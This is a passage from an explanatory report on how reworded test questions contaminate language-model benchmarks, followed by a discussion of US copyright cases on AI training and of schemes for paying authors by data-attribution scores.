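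Another example comes from WinoGrande, a test where each question has a nearly identical twin with the opposite answer. After training on one question of a pair, the models did worse on its twin than on questions they had never seen. The similar wording seems to have led them to give the memorised answer, which was wrong for the twin.

Paraphrases failed most clearly on MMLU. Both Hubble models trained on paraphrased questions scored no better than chance on the originals, even though exact copies had helped other Hubble models answer the same questions. Wei and colleagues suggest that a limited number of test questions is not enough to teach a model the task, so the model only memorises them.

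Part of the problem may be that MMLU is a multiple-choice test, which the model answers with a letter. A model trained on an exact copy of a question can produce the letter as the next token in a familiar sequence, but one trained on a paraphrase has to recognise the question and connect the right answer to its letter. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens of web text scored only 28% on MMLU to begin with, where guessing gives 25%. The version trained on 500 billion tokens scored 54%, but the researchers did not train a model of that kind on paraphrased questions. The result therefore shows only that paraphrases did not help models that were already poor at the test, and a more capable model might have benefited from them.

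## Training on reworded test questions

Paraphrased exam questions did not help the Hubble models answer the originals, but in several fine-tuning experiments, reworded questions greatly raised test scores. These experiments use *benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions with known answers for comparing models. If test questions end up in a model's training data, the benchmark is contaminated and the model's score may be too high. This is normally a problem, but it also makes it easy to measure what reworded documents contribute, because each answer is either right or wrong. Researchers can train a model on new versions of some questions, leave others out, and count how many more of the originals it gets right. The score does not measure whether the answers resemble the training text in wording or style.

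### From a whole test to a few paraphrases

*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* describes an early experiment in which Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had a language model rewrite entire test sets. For example, "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" became "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day". If a detector still recognised a rewritten question, for example by its n-grams, they asked for another version. They then fine-tuned models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the rewritten questions. The table shows the larger models' scores on the original questions.

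| Test | Before | After rewritten questions | After translated questions | After the original test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 54.8% | 85.9% | 80.9% (Chinese) | 100% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 28.7% | 95.3% | not tested | 100% |
| HumanEval (Python) | 36.0% | 81.1% | 48.2% (C) | 100% |

The Chinese versions of MMLU share almost no wording with the English ones, so in that case the model must have learned the content. But the training was extreme, with 16 passes over the rewritten test for MMLU. The training data included a rewritten version of every question, so no questions were left out to test how much the models had learned about the test in general. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) reports inflated scores after similar training of models that answer questions about images.

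Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024), in *LMD3*, used much less test material. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for two passes on about 100,000 practice questions, and for 1,000 of the 14,042 MMLU test questions they mixed in up to three paraphrases, an exact copy, or both. Paraphrases and exact copies each reliably raised accuracy on these questions. According to their regression, one exact copy multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 1.9 and three paraphrases by about 1.8, assuming the usual scaling for ordered variables. For a question the model would otherwise get right half of the time, this would raise the chance of a right answer to roughly 65% and 64%, respectively. The researchers conclude that leaks on this scale probably do not invalidate the benchmark scores of models of this size.

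The researchers also retrained the model four times, each time leaving out the 2,000 to 4,000 practice questions on one broad subject. Accuracy on the omitted subject changed little and in no consistent direction, and leaving out mathematics seemed to affect biology most. The researchers call this experiment inconclusive because they had sorted the questions into subjects automatically and Llama 2 had already learned about all of these subjects in pretraining.

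### Searching Olmo 3's training data

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) examines how often reworded test questions occur in real training data, which experiments with planted paraphrases do not show. The paper uses *soft contamination* to mean training on semantic duplicates of test items. The researchers searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They computed embeddings for 1% of the pretraining data and for everything used afterwards: about 2 million fine-tuning examples, 260,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and 169,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its answers. In total, they compared each test item with about 350 million texts.

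Google's Gemini 3 Flash then classified the closest matches for two programming benchmarks. It found semantic duplicates of every exercise in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and of 76% of the harder competition problems in CodeForces. The search covered only 1% of the pretraining data, so the full data probably contains more duplicates.

However, the researchers defined semantic duplicates broadly. Only 10% of the CodeForces pairs and 19% of the MBPP pairs were paraphrases in the same language, while 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs were different problems that the same algorithm can solve. For example, one MBPP exercise is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any part of a binary string. The matching training item is to find the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. A programmer who counts each 0 as 1 and each 1 as −1 can use the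 second solution for the first problem, but many readers would consider these two related problems rather than one problem reworded.

The judge also made mistakes. The researchers labelled a sample of pairs by hand and ran the judge ten times on each. For CodeForces, it missed 30% of the pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem, but it never marked an unrelated pair as a duplicate. For MBPP, it missed 17% of the special cases and marked unrelated pairs as duplicates 4.5% of the time. The researchers conclude that these errors make duplicates look rarer than they are.

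The CodeForces figure is less certain because it counts a problem if any one of its many candidates is a duplicate. If the judge wrongly accepted 1% of candidates and each problem had 100 candidates, 63% of problems would have at least one false match (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The sample contained only 23 unrelated CodeForces pairs, too few to rule out a 1% error rate, although selected matches were rechecked with a second prompt. The MBPP result is more certain because about 40% of the close matches for a typical exercise were duplicates.

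### Why filters miss them

Developers try to keep test questions out of training data with *decontamination filters*, which usually remove documents that share a run of words with a test item. Spiesberger and colleagues tried standard filters, and none removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates on its own. In the earlier study by Yang and colleagues, a filter for shared runs of ten words caught most exact copies of MMLU questions but none of the rewritten ones.

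Most developers still rely on such filters. Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed the documentation of nine model releases and found that every method described compares strings of text. Only the Gemini 2.5 report mentions a filter based on meaning, but it gives no details. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a newer group of open models, describes a search for shared runs of eight tokens and states that it will not find paraphrased or translated test items.

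Embedding similarity alone is a poor replacement because the right threshold depends on the subject. Yang and colleagues report that a threshold of 0.8 works for questions on abstract algebra but misses reworded questions on sociology, while 0.4 would flag many unrelated algebra questions. They used embeddings to pick candidates and GPT-4 to judge them. In part of The Stack, a large collection of computer code, this method found rewritten versions of 31 of the 164 HumanEval problems. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar combination of text matching and judgements of meaning, but for only 1,535 training tasks. Checking trillions of pretraining tokens this way would cost far more.

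A developer may not notice the problem in the scores either. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that the model was accidentally trained on paraphrased material derived from GPQA, a difficult science test. Its developers had watched for sudden jumps in the scores during training, but the GPQA score rose slowly and looked like ordinary progress.

### Gains on questions left out of training

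To measure the effect of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on new versions of half the questions in a benchmark and tested it on both halves. They did this with MBPP and two reasoning tests, MuSR and ZebraLogic. MuSR contains long murder mysteries in which the model has to decide which of two suspects is guilty. The facts behind each mystery are public, so the researchers could generate a new story with the same solution. They paraphrased ZebraLogic's logic puzzles. For MBPP, they reworded the tasks and had Claude Opus 4.5 write new solutions.

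The last column of the table gives the score on a related test: True Detective for MuSR, ARC Challenge for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning data | Half used in training | Other half | Related test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| MuSR | Similar non-duplicates | – | 68.6% | 25.1% |
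| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| ZebraLogic | Similar non-duplicates | – | 22.9% | – |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| MBPP | Similar non-duplicates | – | 48.8% | 53.1% |

On MuSR, training on semantic duplicates helped almost as much as training on exact copies, and both helped just as much on the half of the mysteries that the researchers had left out of training. The training data contained no reworded versions of those mysteries, only other mysteries of the same kind. Most of the 20-point gain must therefore come from learning how to solve such mysteries rather than from training on the same mystery in other words.

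The MuSR training examples included step-by-step solutions by a stronger "teacher" model. In a shorter run, Olmo 3 scored 86% to 87% after training on solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, which itself scores 91.6% on MuSR. It scored 81% to 83% after training on solutions by GPT-4.1 mini, which itself scores 84.0%. The choice of teacher affected Olmo 3's score more than the choice between exact copies and semantic duplicates.

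Spiesberger and colleagues use the term *shallow generalisation* for gains that extend to new questions from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. The evidence that the MuSR gains are shallow is weak, because Olmo 3 scores close to chance on True Detective, a related benchmark that may be too hard to show an improvement. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP questions also raised the HumanEval score by almost 12 points, so the MBPP gain was not shallow.

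Training on exact copies of half the MBPP exercises raised the score on that half by 16.6 points, but raised the score on the other half by only 2.4 points. Training on semantic duplicates raised the score by 8.7 points on the half used in training and 7.2 points on the other half. This fits the finding that models can use knowledge more flexibly when they learn it from varied text, but each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the 7.2-point gain could be partly or entirely due to chance.

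On ZebraLogic, training on exact copies raised the scores on the two halves by 11.5 and 6.5 points, while training on paraphrases made little difference. Training on puzzles that were paraphrased and also had their clues reordered and categories replaced lowered the scores by more than 8 points. These results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data already contained exact copies of about half of the puzzles.

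### Similar text that is not a duplicate

The rows for similar non-duplicates give the results of fine-tuning Olmo 3 on the texts from its training data whose embeddings were closest to the test items, excluding duplicates. If a shared topic were enough to help, these texts should have raised the scores. The MuSR score rose by 2.6 points with examples from the fine-tuning data and fell by 0.7 points with examples from the reinforcement learning data. The MBPP score rose by 2.4 points. All three changes are small enough to be due to chance. The ZebraLogic score fell by 14 points.

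Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that topical similarity does not explain the gains from semantic duplicates. Their result is also a reason to be cautious about the source passage's high rank for same-topic text in the 2024 rewriting test, because a document can rank high by its gradients even if training on it does not improve any answers.

The strength of the control depends on how similar the texts were to the test questions. For MuSR, even the closest texts had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4. Among the pairs the judge labelled, almost none below 0.35 were duplicates, compared with 60% to 85% of those above 0.8. A text at 0.4 may have little in common with a murder mystery. The mysteries in the other half of the benchmark were much more similar in form, and training on them raised the score by 20 points even though they were not duplicates either. So on MuSR, loosely related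 text did not help, but different problems of the same type, with worked solutions, helped a great deal.

Python exercises are common in training data, so the MBPP control probably used closer matches. But the contrast with semantic duplicates is weaker on MBPP. On the half left out of training, the model scored 53.6% after training on semantic duplicates and 48.8% after training on similar non-duplicates, a difference of about one standard error. It also scored 48.8% after training on exact copies.

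The control texts were also at a disadvantage because Olmo 3 had already trained on them. A second exposure might add little even if the first had helped. The benchmarks also test reasoning and programming, where a shared subject may help less than it does with facts. In the retraining experiment by Nadkarni and colleagues, for example, documents that mentioned only Paris or only France seemed to help models learn France's capital.

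### Duplicates at a natural rate

Fine-tuning only on duplicates exaggerates their effect, so the researchers also mixed them into ordinary data. They based the proportion on MBPP, where about 40% of the 0.1% of training texts closest to a given exercise were duplicates of it, or about 4 in every 10,000 texts (0.4 × 0.001). They applied this rate to MuSR, which has no natural duplicates in Olmo 3's data, by replacing 500 of 10,000 fine-tuning examples with four new versions of each of 125 mysteries. These versions changed some facts but kept the solution and the necessary reasoning. The table shows the scores after ten passes through the data.

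| Model | Half of MuSR | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Used in training | 52.5% | 69.4% | 75.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Other | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Used in training | 60.4% | 73.6% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Other | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Used in training | 62.3% | 77.6% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Other | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

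Training on semantic duplicates raised the score on the other half by 10 to 11 points in all three models. For Olmo 3, there was no difference after five passes, and part of the later gap arose because the score of the model trained without duplicates fell from 57.4% to 51.0%.

The extra gain on the half used in training, compared with the other half, is a rough estimate of how much a reworded version or exact copy contributed to the answer to its own mystery. This extra gain was only 3 to 6 points with semantic duplicates, compared with 23 to 32 points with exact copies. The models mostly learned a general skill from the reworded mysteries, while they also learned the answers to particular mysteries from exact copies.

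The duplication rate is natural only in a limited sense, because it comes from simple Python exercises, which many people write in similar forms. The search found only a few duplicates for a typical CodeForces problem. Because the training data included duplicates of all 125 mysteries, murder mysteries made up 5% of it. Over ten passes, the models trained on versions of each mystery 40 times in total. Training on 500 mysteries that duplicated no test item might improve a model's results on the other half just as much.

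### From fine-tuning to pretraining

These results may not apply to pretraining, where a reworded question often has no worked solution next to it. In the natural-rate experiment, the training loss covered only the answers. Pretraining also teaches a model to predict the question, so part of what the model learns from the text is wording that may never recur.

In one pretraining experiment, training on test problems did not help models solve reworded versions. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, added up to 3,162 exact copies of MATH, a set of competition problems, to the training data of models with 34 to 344 million parameters. At about 100 copies, scores on the original problems jumped close to the maximum. When the problems were reworded with the same numbers, the models solved no more than 0.04% of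 them, the same as models that had not trained on the test. The models trained on exact copies and were tested on reworded questions, which is the reverse of soft contamination, and they were too small to have learned much mathematics. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) gives a similar reason for leaving reworded questions out of its pretraining experiments: earlier studies had found their effect only in much larger models.

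A lower score on reworded questions is harder to interpret for larger models. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) points out that rewording can improve a model's answers as well as worsen them, so some apparent signs of contamination may only reflect sensitivity to wording.

In a pretraining run by Bordt and Pawelczyk, the effect of training on exact test questions faded as the model trained on other text, but was still detectable for questions repeated 144 times. Fine-tuning comes at the end, so less training follows to weaken its effect.

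Some evidence suggests that similar documents contribute during pretraining. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched the training data of several models for programs similar to the solutions of MBPP exercises, including programs with the same structure but different variable names. StarCoderBase, a model with 15.5 billion parameters, solved 72% of the tenth of exercises with the closest matches and 22% of the tenth with the most distant ones. It also did better on exercises with perfect matches in its training data than on the rest, while Pythia and CodeGen-NL, which were trained on a different collection, generally did worse on them. Those exercises were therefore probably not easier, and the matching programs more likely explain StarCoderBase's advantage.

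## What the findings mean for copyright and for paying authors

Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, such as the wording of a report or the invented events of a novel. It does not protect facts, ideas or methods, so anyone who reads that the morning ferry leaves Port Ellery at 9:15 may say so in their own words. Much of what documents contributed in the experiments was unprotected, such as the formula for a slope, a person's employer or a way of solving murder mysteries. But copyright covers more than exact words, and US courts have not settled whether developers need permission to train on a work.

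### When a rewording can infringe

An author who sues over a model's output has to show that the defendant copied the work and that the output is *substantially similar* to its protected parts. Evidence that a document contributed to an output helps prove only the copying. If the output is a new story that shares nothing protected with the document, the claim fails no matter how much the document contributed.

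Two texts can be similar under copyright law without sharing sentences. In a group of lawsuits in New York, authors allege that ChatGPT can produce accurate summaries of their books and outlines for sequels. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Can't Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025) reports that on October 27, 2025, Judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss their claim that such outputs infringe their copyrights, relying on two outputs about George R.R. Martin's novels. He used the "more discerning observer" test, which compares only the elements that copyright protects. Cullen and Dykman's *AI Lawsuits Are Coming*, a law firm article, reports that he counted setting, plot and characters among these elements, and found that the summaries contained characters' names and traits and key plot points. The test also considers how an author selected and arranged the elements of a work,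 as Syracuse Law Review's *OpenAI Gets Denied Dismissal in Copyright Infringement Claim* explains.

OpenAI had pointed to an earlier ruling in which Stein found that summaries of news articles were not substantially similar to the articles (Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025)). The two results are compatible because a short summary of a news article mostly takes facts, which copyright does not protect, while a summary of a novel takes events that the author made up.

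Text that was reworded more heavily in the experiments does not necessarily carry less legal risk, because a retelling of a novel in entirely new words may infringe copyright, while a close paraphrase of a timetable may be harmless.

The ruling only allowed the claim to continue. Stein decided that a reasonable jury could find the outputs similar, but he did not decide whether they are *fair use*, the US rule that permits some copying without permission. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that two further orders in 2026 narrowed the claims in the litigation. The claim about summaries may therefore have changed since 2025.

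### Copying during training

An author can also object to the copy a developer made for training, whatever the model later generates. An appeals court accepted such a claim even though the product's output contained none of the plaintiff's text.

ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine that wrote no text of its own and answered legal questions with passages from court opinions, which are free to use. ROSS trained it on about 25,000 memos from contractors. Each memo had a question and several passages labelled by how well they answered it. The contractors based many questions on headnotes, the short statements of legal points that editors at Westlaw, a legal database owned by Thomson Reuters, add to opinions. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held on September 29 in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) that the headnotes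 were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use of them was not fair. ROSS had wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and had used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's.

The lower court in this case had to decide whether a memo's question came from the headnote or from the opinion beneath it, a problem that also arises in training data attribution. It compared each of 2,830 headnotes with the matching question and opinion. For 2,243 of them, the question was so close to the headnote and so far from the opinion that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. This method works only if some of the source's distinctive wording survives, so it could not have detected copying in a question that stated the same legal point in completely new words.

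The Third Circuit emphasised that the case was not about generative AI, but copyright lawyers expect parties in other AI lawsuits to test its reasoning soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The decision shows that a developer can be liable for training even if the output resembles nothing in the work. The court did not need to measure how much the headnotes had improved the search engine.

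### Harm from text that copies nothing

When courts decide whether something is fair use, they consider its purpose and its effect on the market for the original, among other factors. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (Northern District of California), a group of authors sued Meta for training language models on their books. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on June 25, 2025, but suggested that future plaintiffs might win with an argument called *market dilution*. Under this theory, a model can produce books on similar subjects in the same genre, and these may take sales from the originals "even if those works aren't themselves infringing" (quoted in Goodwin, *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta's Training of AI Models*, 2025).

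Chhabria thought famous writers might lose little, but large numbers of generated books could keep "the next Agatha Christie" from being noticed. The authors in this case had offered almost no evidence, but he expected authors with better evidence to win often, according to Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors' Revenge*. He also rejected Meta's suggestion that making developers pay for training text would harm the public interest, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*.

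The Copyright Office supported the dilution theory in a May 2025 report, which said that some training uses may be fair and others may not (EconoTimes, *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*, 2026). On September 1, 2026, the Justice Department argued in the New York litigation that training on copyrighted works is fair use, and called the dilution theory "deeply flawed" (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*, 2026). The law professor Sag largely agrees with the department in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (2026). He notes that Judge Chhabria's remarks on dilution did not decide the case, but also that Judge Stein is free to ignore the department's view.

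Dilution concerns text that shares a genre or subject with a work and little else, like the violin story in the 2024 rewriting test. The harm does not depend on how much the work contributed. If generated romances take sales from a new novelist, her loss is the same whether her book strongly affected the model, barely affected it or was never in the training data.

A developer might still use contribution in its defence by arguing that leaving out one plaintiff's book would not have noticeably changed the model, so copying that book caused no harm. As in the example of the five documents about the lighthouse, the weakness of this argument is that it would apply equally to every book in the collection, even if the model could not have written a novel had all of them been left out. A court that wanted to measure the harm would have to consider the books as a group. Sag (2026) argues in *Brief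 of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that the rights of individual authors are a poor fit for collective harm of this kind.

In September 2026, the parties in New York asked Stein to decide without a trial whether OpenAI's training was fair use. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that on November 6 he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups and individuals. He had not yet ruled in mid-November. One dispute is about licence fees. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which supports the authors and publishers, argues that a market for training licences already exists and that damage to it counts as harm. Sag argues that copyright owners cannot control a market for transformative uses, which give the copied work a new purpose, and that licensing is impossible at the scale of the internet.

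### The case for royalties without resemblance

The royalties that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024 for cases like the violin story are a matter of what data owners deserve, so the proposal could be right even if current copyright law gives them nothing. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. A training document can contribute to an output that does not resemble it.
2. A score such as the in-run Shapley value measures this contribution well enough to set a payment.
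3. People whose work contributes to a commercial product deserve part of the income from it.
4. The payment can be divided fairly among all the documents that contributed.
5. Developers should therefore pay royalties even where the output resembles none of the documents.

The evidence for the claim in step 1 is good for groups of documents, such as the murder mysteries that helped models solve new ones, but much weaker for single documents in ordinary pretraining.

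### Suppressing copies without removing their source

*ParaPO* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2025) shows why a payment based only on visible copying could fall even if the model depended on the authors' work as much as before.

They gave Llama 3.1 8B the first 64 tokens of a million web documents and selected the 16,000 passages that the model continued most accurately. A larger model paraphrased each passage. They then trained the smaller model to prefer the paraphrase to the original, using the loss

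−ln σ(β × (a − b)),

where a is the change in the paraphrase's log-probability since the start of this training, b is the same for the original passage, β is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start, a and b are both zero and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1, the paraphrase stays as likely as before and the original's log-probability falls by 20 nats, the loss drops to 0.13. The model can therefore do what the training asks simply by making one particular wording less likely. It has no reason to forget the content, because the preferred text has the same content.

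| Measure | Before | After ParaPO |
|---|---|---|
| Book passages the model continued with more than half of the original wording | 15.6% | 1.6% |
| Web passages continued in the same way | 33.4% | 21.6% |
| Runs of 11 tokens in creative writing that also occur in the Pile | 17.3% | 12.9% |
| Well-known books and poems quoted correctly on request | 26.5% | 1.5% |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 64.0% | 61.2% |

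A royalty for copied book passages would have fallen by about 90%, while the model kept nearly all the knowledge that MMLU tests.

Chen and colleagues also trained Tulu 3 8B, a version of Llama 3.1 that follows instructions, to copy or avoid copying depending on an instruction before the user's request. Before this training, it quoted 28.0% of the requested books and poems correctly. Afterwards, it quoted 27.5% when the instruction allowed copying and 10.5% when it did not. Since the same parameters produced both results, the model had kept most of the memorised text.

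The researchers did not measure how much the paraphrased output still depended on any particular document. They also point out that the method does not stop a model from reproducing events, characters or style. A model trained this way could still write the kind of plot summary that Stein considered potentially infringing.

### Paying by a score that developers can influence

Payment by contribution has a similar weakness. *FU-AUTHOR*, a workshop paper by Keating, Torp and colleagues (November 2026), showed that a developer can reduce the payments through ordinary further training, without changing the data or the scoring method and without seeing the scores.

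The researchers trained NanoGPT, a small language model, on the 20 most popular copyright-free books from Project Gutenberg. In each of five versions of the experiment, they treated 15 of the books as the work of authors to be paid and the other five as free. The model continued 200 openings taken from the books. For five positions in each continuation, the researchers used an attribution method to rank all the training examples and divided the money equally among the top 1,000.

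The two methods used, TRAK and LoGra, both compress the gradients of the generated text and the training examples, then compare them. TRAK compresses the gradients by random projection, while LoGra uses a projection based on the structure of each layer.

The table shows the authors' share of each dollar before and after further training at three strengths. It also shows how often another language model matched the generated text to the right book, and how well NanoGPT predicted parts of the authors' books left out of its training.

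| Further training | Authors' share, TRAK | Authors' share, LoGra | Text matched to the right book | Correct next tokens in the authors' books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.72 | $0.72 | 67.4% | 68.1% |
| Mild | $0.65 | $0.67 | 82.4% | 60.5% |
| Medium | $0.47 | $0.61 | 79.2% | 58.0% |
| Strong | $0.26 | $0.60 | 82.1% | 48.4% |

The strongest version cut the authors' payments by 62.5% under TRAK and 16.7% under LoGra, even though the text had become easier to match to their books. Under TRAK, the payment to the author who lost the most fell from 13 cents to 1 cent. In a separate demonstration, the model wrote about Luke and the Death Star, and George Lucas's share for that text fell from 45 cents to 10 cents.

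Keating and colleagues attribute the result to gradient size. Further training changes how well a model predicts different texts, and gradient-based scores tend to shift towards the texts it predicts less well. This fits the earlier finding that a word's gradient shrinks once the model predicts it confidently. If payments were based on these scores, a developer could therefore train more on an author's books and pay less for them.

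The last column makes this conclusion less certain. After the strongest training, the model was much worse at predicting unseen parts of the authors' books. It had lost some of what it had learned from them, so part of the lower payment could reflect that loss. The researchers suspect that the model had overfitted to the authors' text. The mild version is a more convincing example of wrong payment, but it reduced the authors' share by only 9.1% under TRAK and 6.9% under LoGra. The researchers also did not retrain the model without particular books, so it is unclear what the right payments would have been at any stage.

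Even so, a payment system needs more than a score that is accurate on an ordinary model. The experiment's conditions favoured the authors, since the independent party that calculated the payments had the real data and model. The gap between TRAK and LoGra is a problem in itself, because the authors would receive either 26 or 60 cents of the same dollar, depending on the method. Keating and colleagues tested only one small model and two methods that analyse it after training. An in-run score might be harder to manipulate in this way, but it is difficult to apply to text that the model writes later.

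### Does contribution create a claim?

Even a perfect score would not determine whether anyone is owed money. A novelist learns to write by reading hundreds of novels and pays no royalties to their authors for the facts, techniques and style she picks up. The Justice Department described training similarly, as learning "statistical patterns in written text, including vocabulary, syntax, and knowledge". If a model also takes only what copyright does not protect, it is hard to see why authors should be paid for that contribution when the novelist owes them no royalties.

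Attribution scores cannot separate the parts of a document that copyright protects from the parts it does not. A web page about slopes may raise the probability of an answer through its formula, its order of steps or its phrasing, and the influence score combines all of these. By contrast, judges applying the "more discerning observer" test set the unprotected parts aside before they compare two works. A royalty proportional to the score could therefore pay largely for unprotected facts and methods.

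Supporters of payment can answer that the comparison with a reader leaves out how developers obtain and use the text. The novelist bought her books or borrowed them from a library, while a developer copies whole works, in some cases from pirated collections, and the resulting model can produce competing books far faster than any person. The ROSS decision and the dilution theory give these objections some legal support.

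This answer is a reason to pay for access or to compensate authors for lost sales, but not to pay royalties in proportion to contribution. A book's contribution does not show whether either payment is due, since a pirated book may have hardly affected the model, and a book that influenced the model heavily may have lost no sales. The Authors Alliance, a group of authors that supports OpenAI's position on dilution, also warns that a rule made for AI would spread beyond it (Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*). The same concern applies to royalties for learned facts, which authors might also demand from historians and encyclopedias.

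A better argument for paying by contribution is economic. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* that developers depend on new, high-quality text, and that people will write less of it if they get nothing in return. On this view, it makes sense to pay for the documents most useful for training, including those whose value lies in facts. But the payments would have to encourage the right kind of work, and whether they do depends on how they are divided.

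### Dividing the money among reworded sources

Suppose a newspaper discovers that the Skarn Island ferry company falsified its safety records, and four websites rewrite the story. Any one of the five articles is enough to teach the model the fact, and a correct answer about it earns $1 for the sources. Paying each source by its leave-one-out effect would give nobody anything. The Shapley value would give each article 20 cents, so the four websites would together earn four times as much as the newspaper.

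Now suppose that one of the websites publishes five more versions in different words. There are then ten interchangeable articles, each worth 10 cents, so that website collects 60 cents and the newspaper's payment falls to 10. Paying equal amounts for documents with the same effect seems fair when the documents are independent, but here it rewards rewriting. The equal payments to the top 1,000 examples in Keating and colleagues' experiment could also reward rewriting, since additional versions could take up more of the 1,000 places.

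The payment system could treat all versions of a story as one source and pay whoever published it first. It would then need to recognise paraphrases reliably, which the filters for duplicates and test questions failed to do. It would also need to identify each source's author. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, note that most web pages have no machine-readable information about their authors or a way to pay them.

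### Credit for similarity, influence or use

Wührl and colleagues define attribution broadly, as acknowledging that a model used a work in some way to produce an output. Credit could therefore depend on how similar the work is to the output, on how much it causally influenced the output, or simply on whether it was used in training. The ferry investigation shows how much the results would differ.

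| Basis for credit | Who receives it for the answer about the ferry company | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | The article closest to the answer in wording or meaning, possibly a rewrite | The model may have learned the fact elsewhere, and training can suppress similar wording |
| Causal influence | No single article by leave-one-out effect, all five equally by Shapley value | Methods disagree, and further training can shift the scores |
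| Use in training | Every author in the training data, whatever the answer says | Payment has no connection to what the model writes |

The best basis depends on what the credit is for. Wührl and colleagues observe that a blanket licence may satisfy an author who mainly wants income. Such a licence does not require anyone to trace individual outputs. An author who wants a reputation as an expert needs to be named when the model uses their work. Readers want a source that confirms a generated statement, and as Worledge and colleagues point out, that source need not have been in the training data.

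Because these interests conflict, Wührl and colleagues reject a single attribution system. They propose that creators, users, publishers, platforms and AI companies negotiate criteria for each area, such as fact-checking or creative writing, and then test whether the result serves their goals. For example, a newsworthy claim needs a source, but the statement that grass is green does not. Searching for matching text may be enough to find the source of some facts, but it cannot trace a writer's style. Unequal bargaining power is a difficulty for this proposal, since the researchers themselves describe large publishers and platforms as much stronger than individual writers.

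Sources are easier to credit when a chatbot looks up web pages before it answers, because the system has a record of the pages it retrieved. The law may also treat retrieval differently from training. Rijo reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, in a brief supporting neither side in the New York litigation, argues that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use but that reproducing retrieved pages in answers probably is not.

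Kandpal and Raffel suggest basing payment on use, regardless of influence, and setting the price at what it would cost to pay people to write the training data again. They assume a typing speed of 30 words per minute, with no time for thought or research, and an hourly wage of $3.85, the median of the minimum wages in 167 countries. A novel of 70,000 words would then cost $150. Even at these rates, writing the data would have cost at least ten times as much as training the model for each of the 64 models they examined, and about 300 times as much for GPT-4. The cost of writing one training dataset would exceed 10% of annual revenue for eight of ten AI developers, and would exceed their entire annual revenue for three.

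This method pays every author for their own words, so it doesn't have to divide credit among sources that repeat the same information. But it doesn't account for quality, so the newspaper would earn no more per word for investigating the ferry company than the websites would for rewriting its report.
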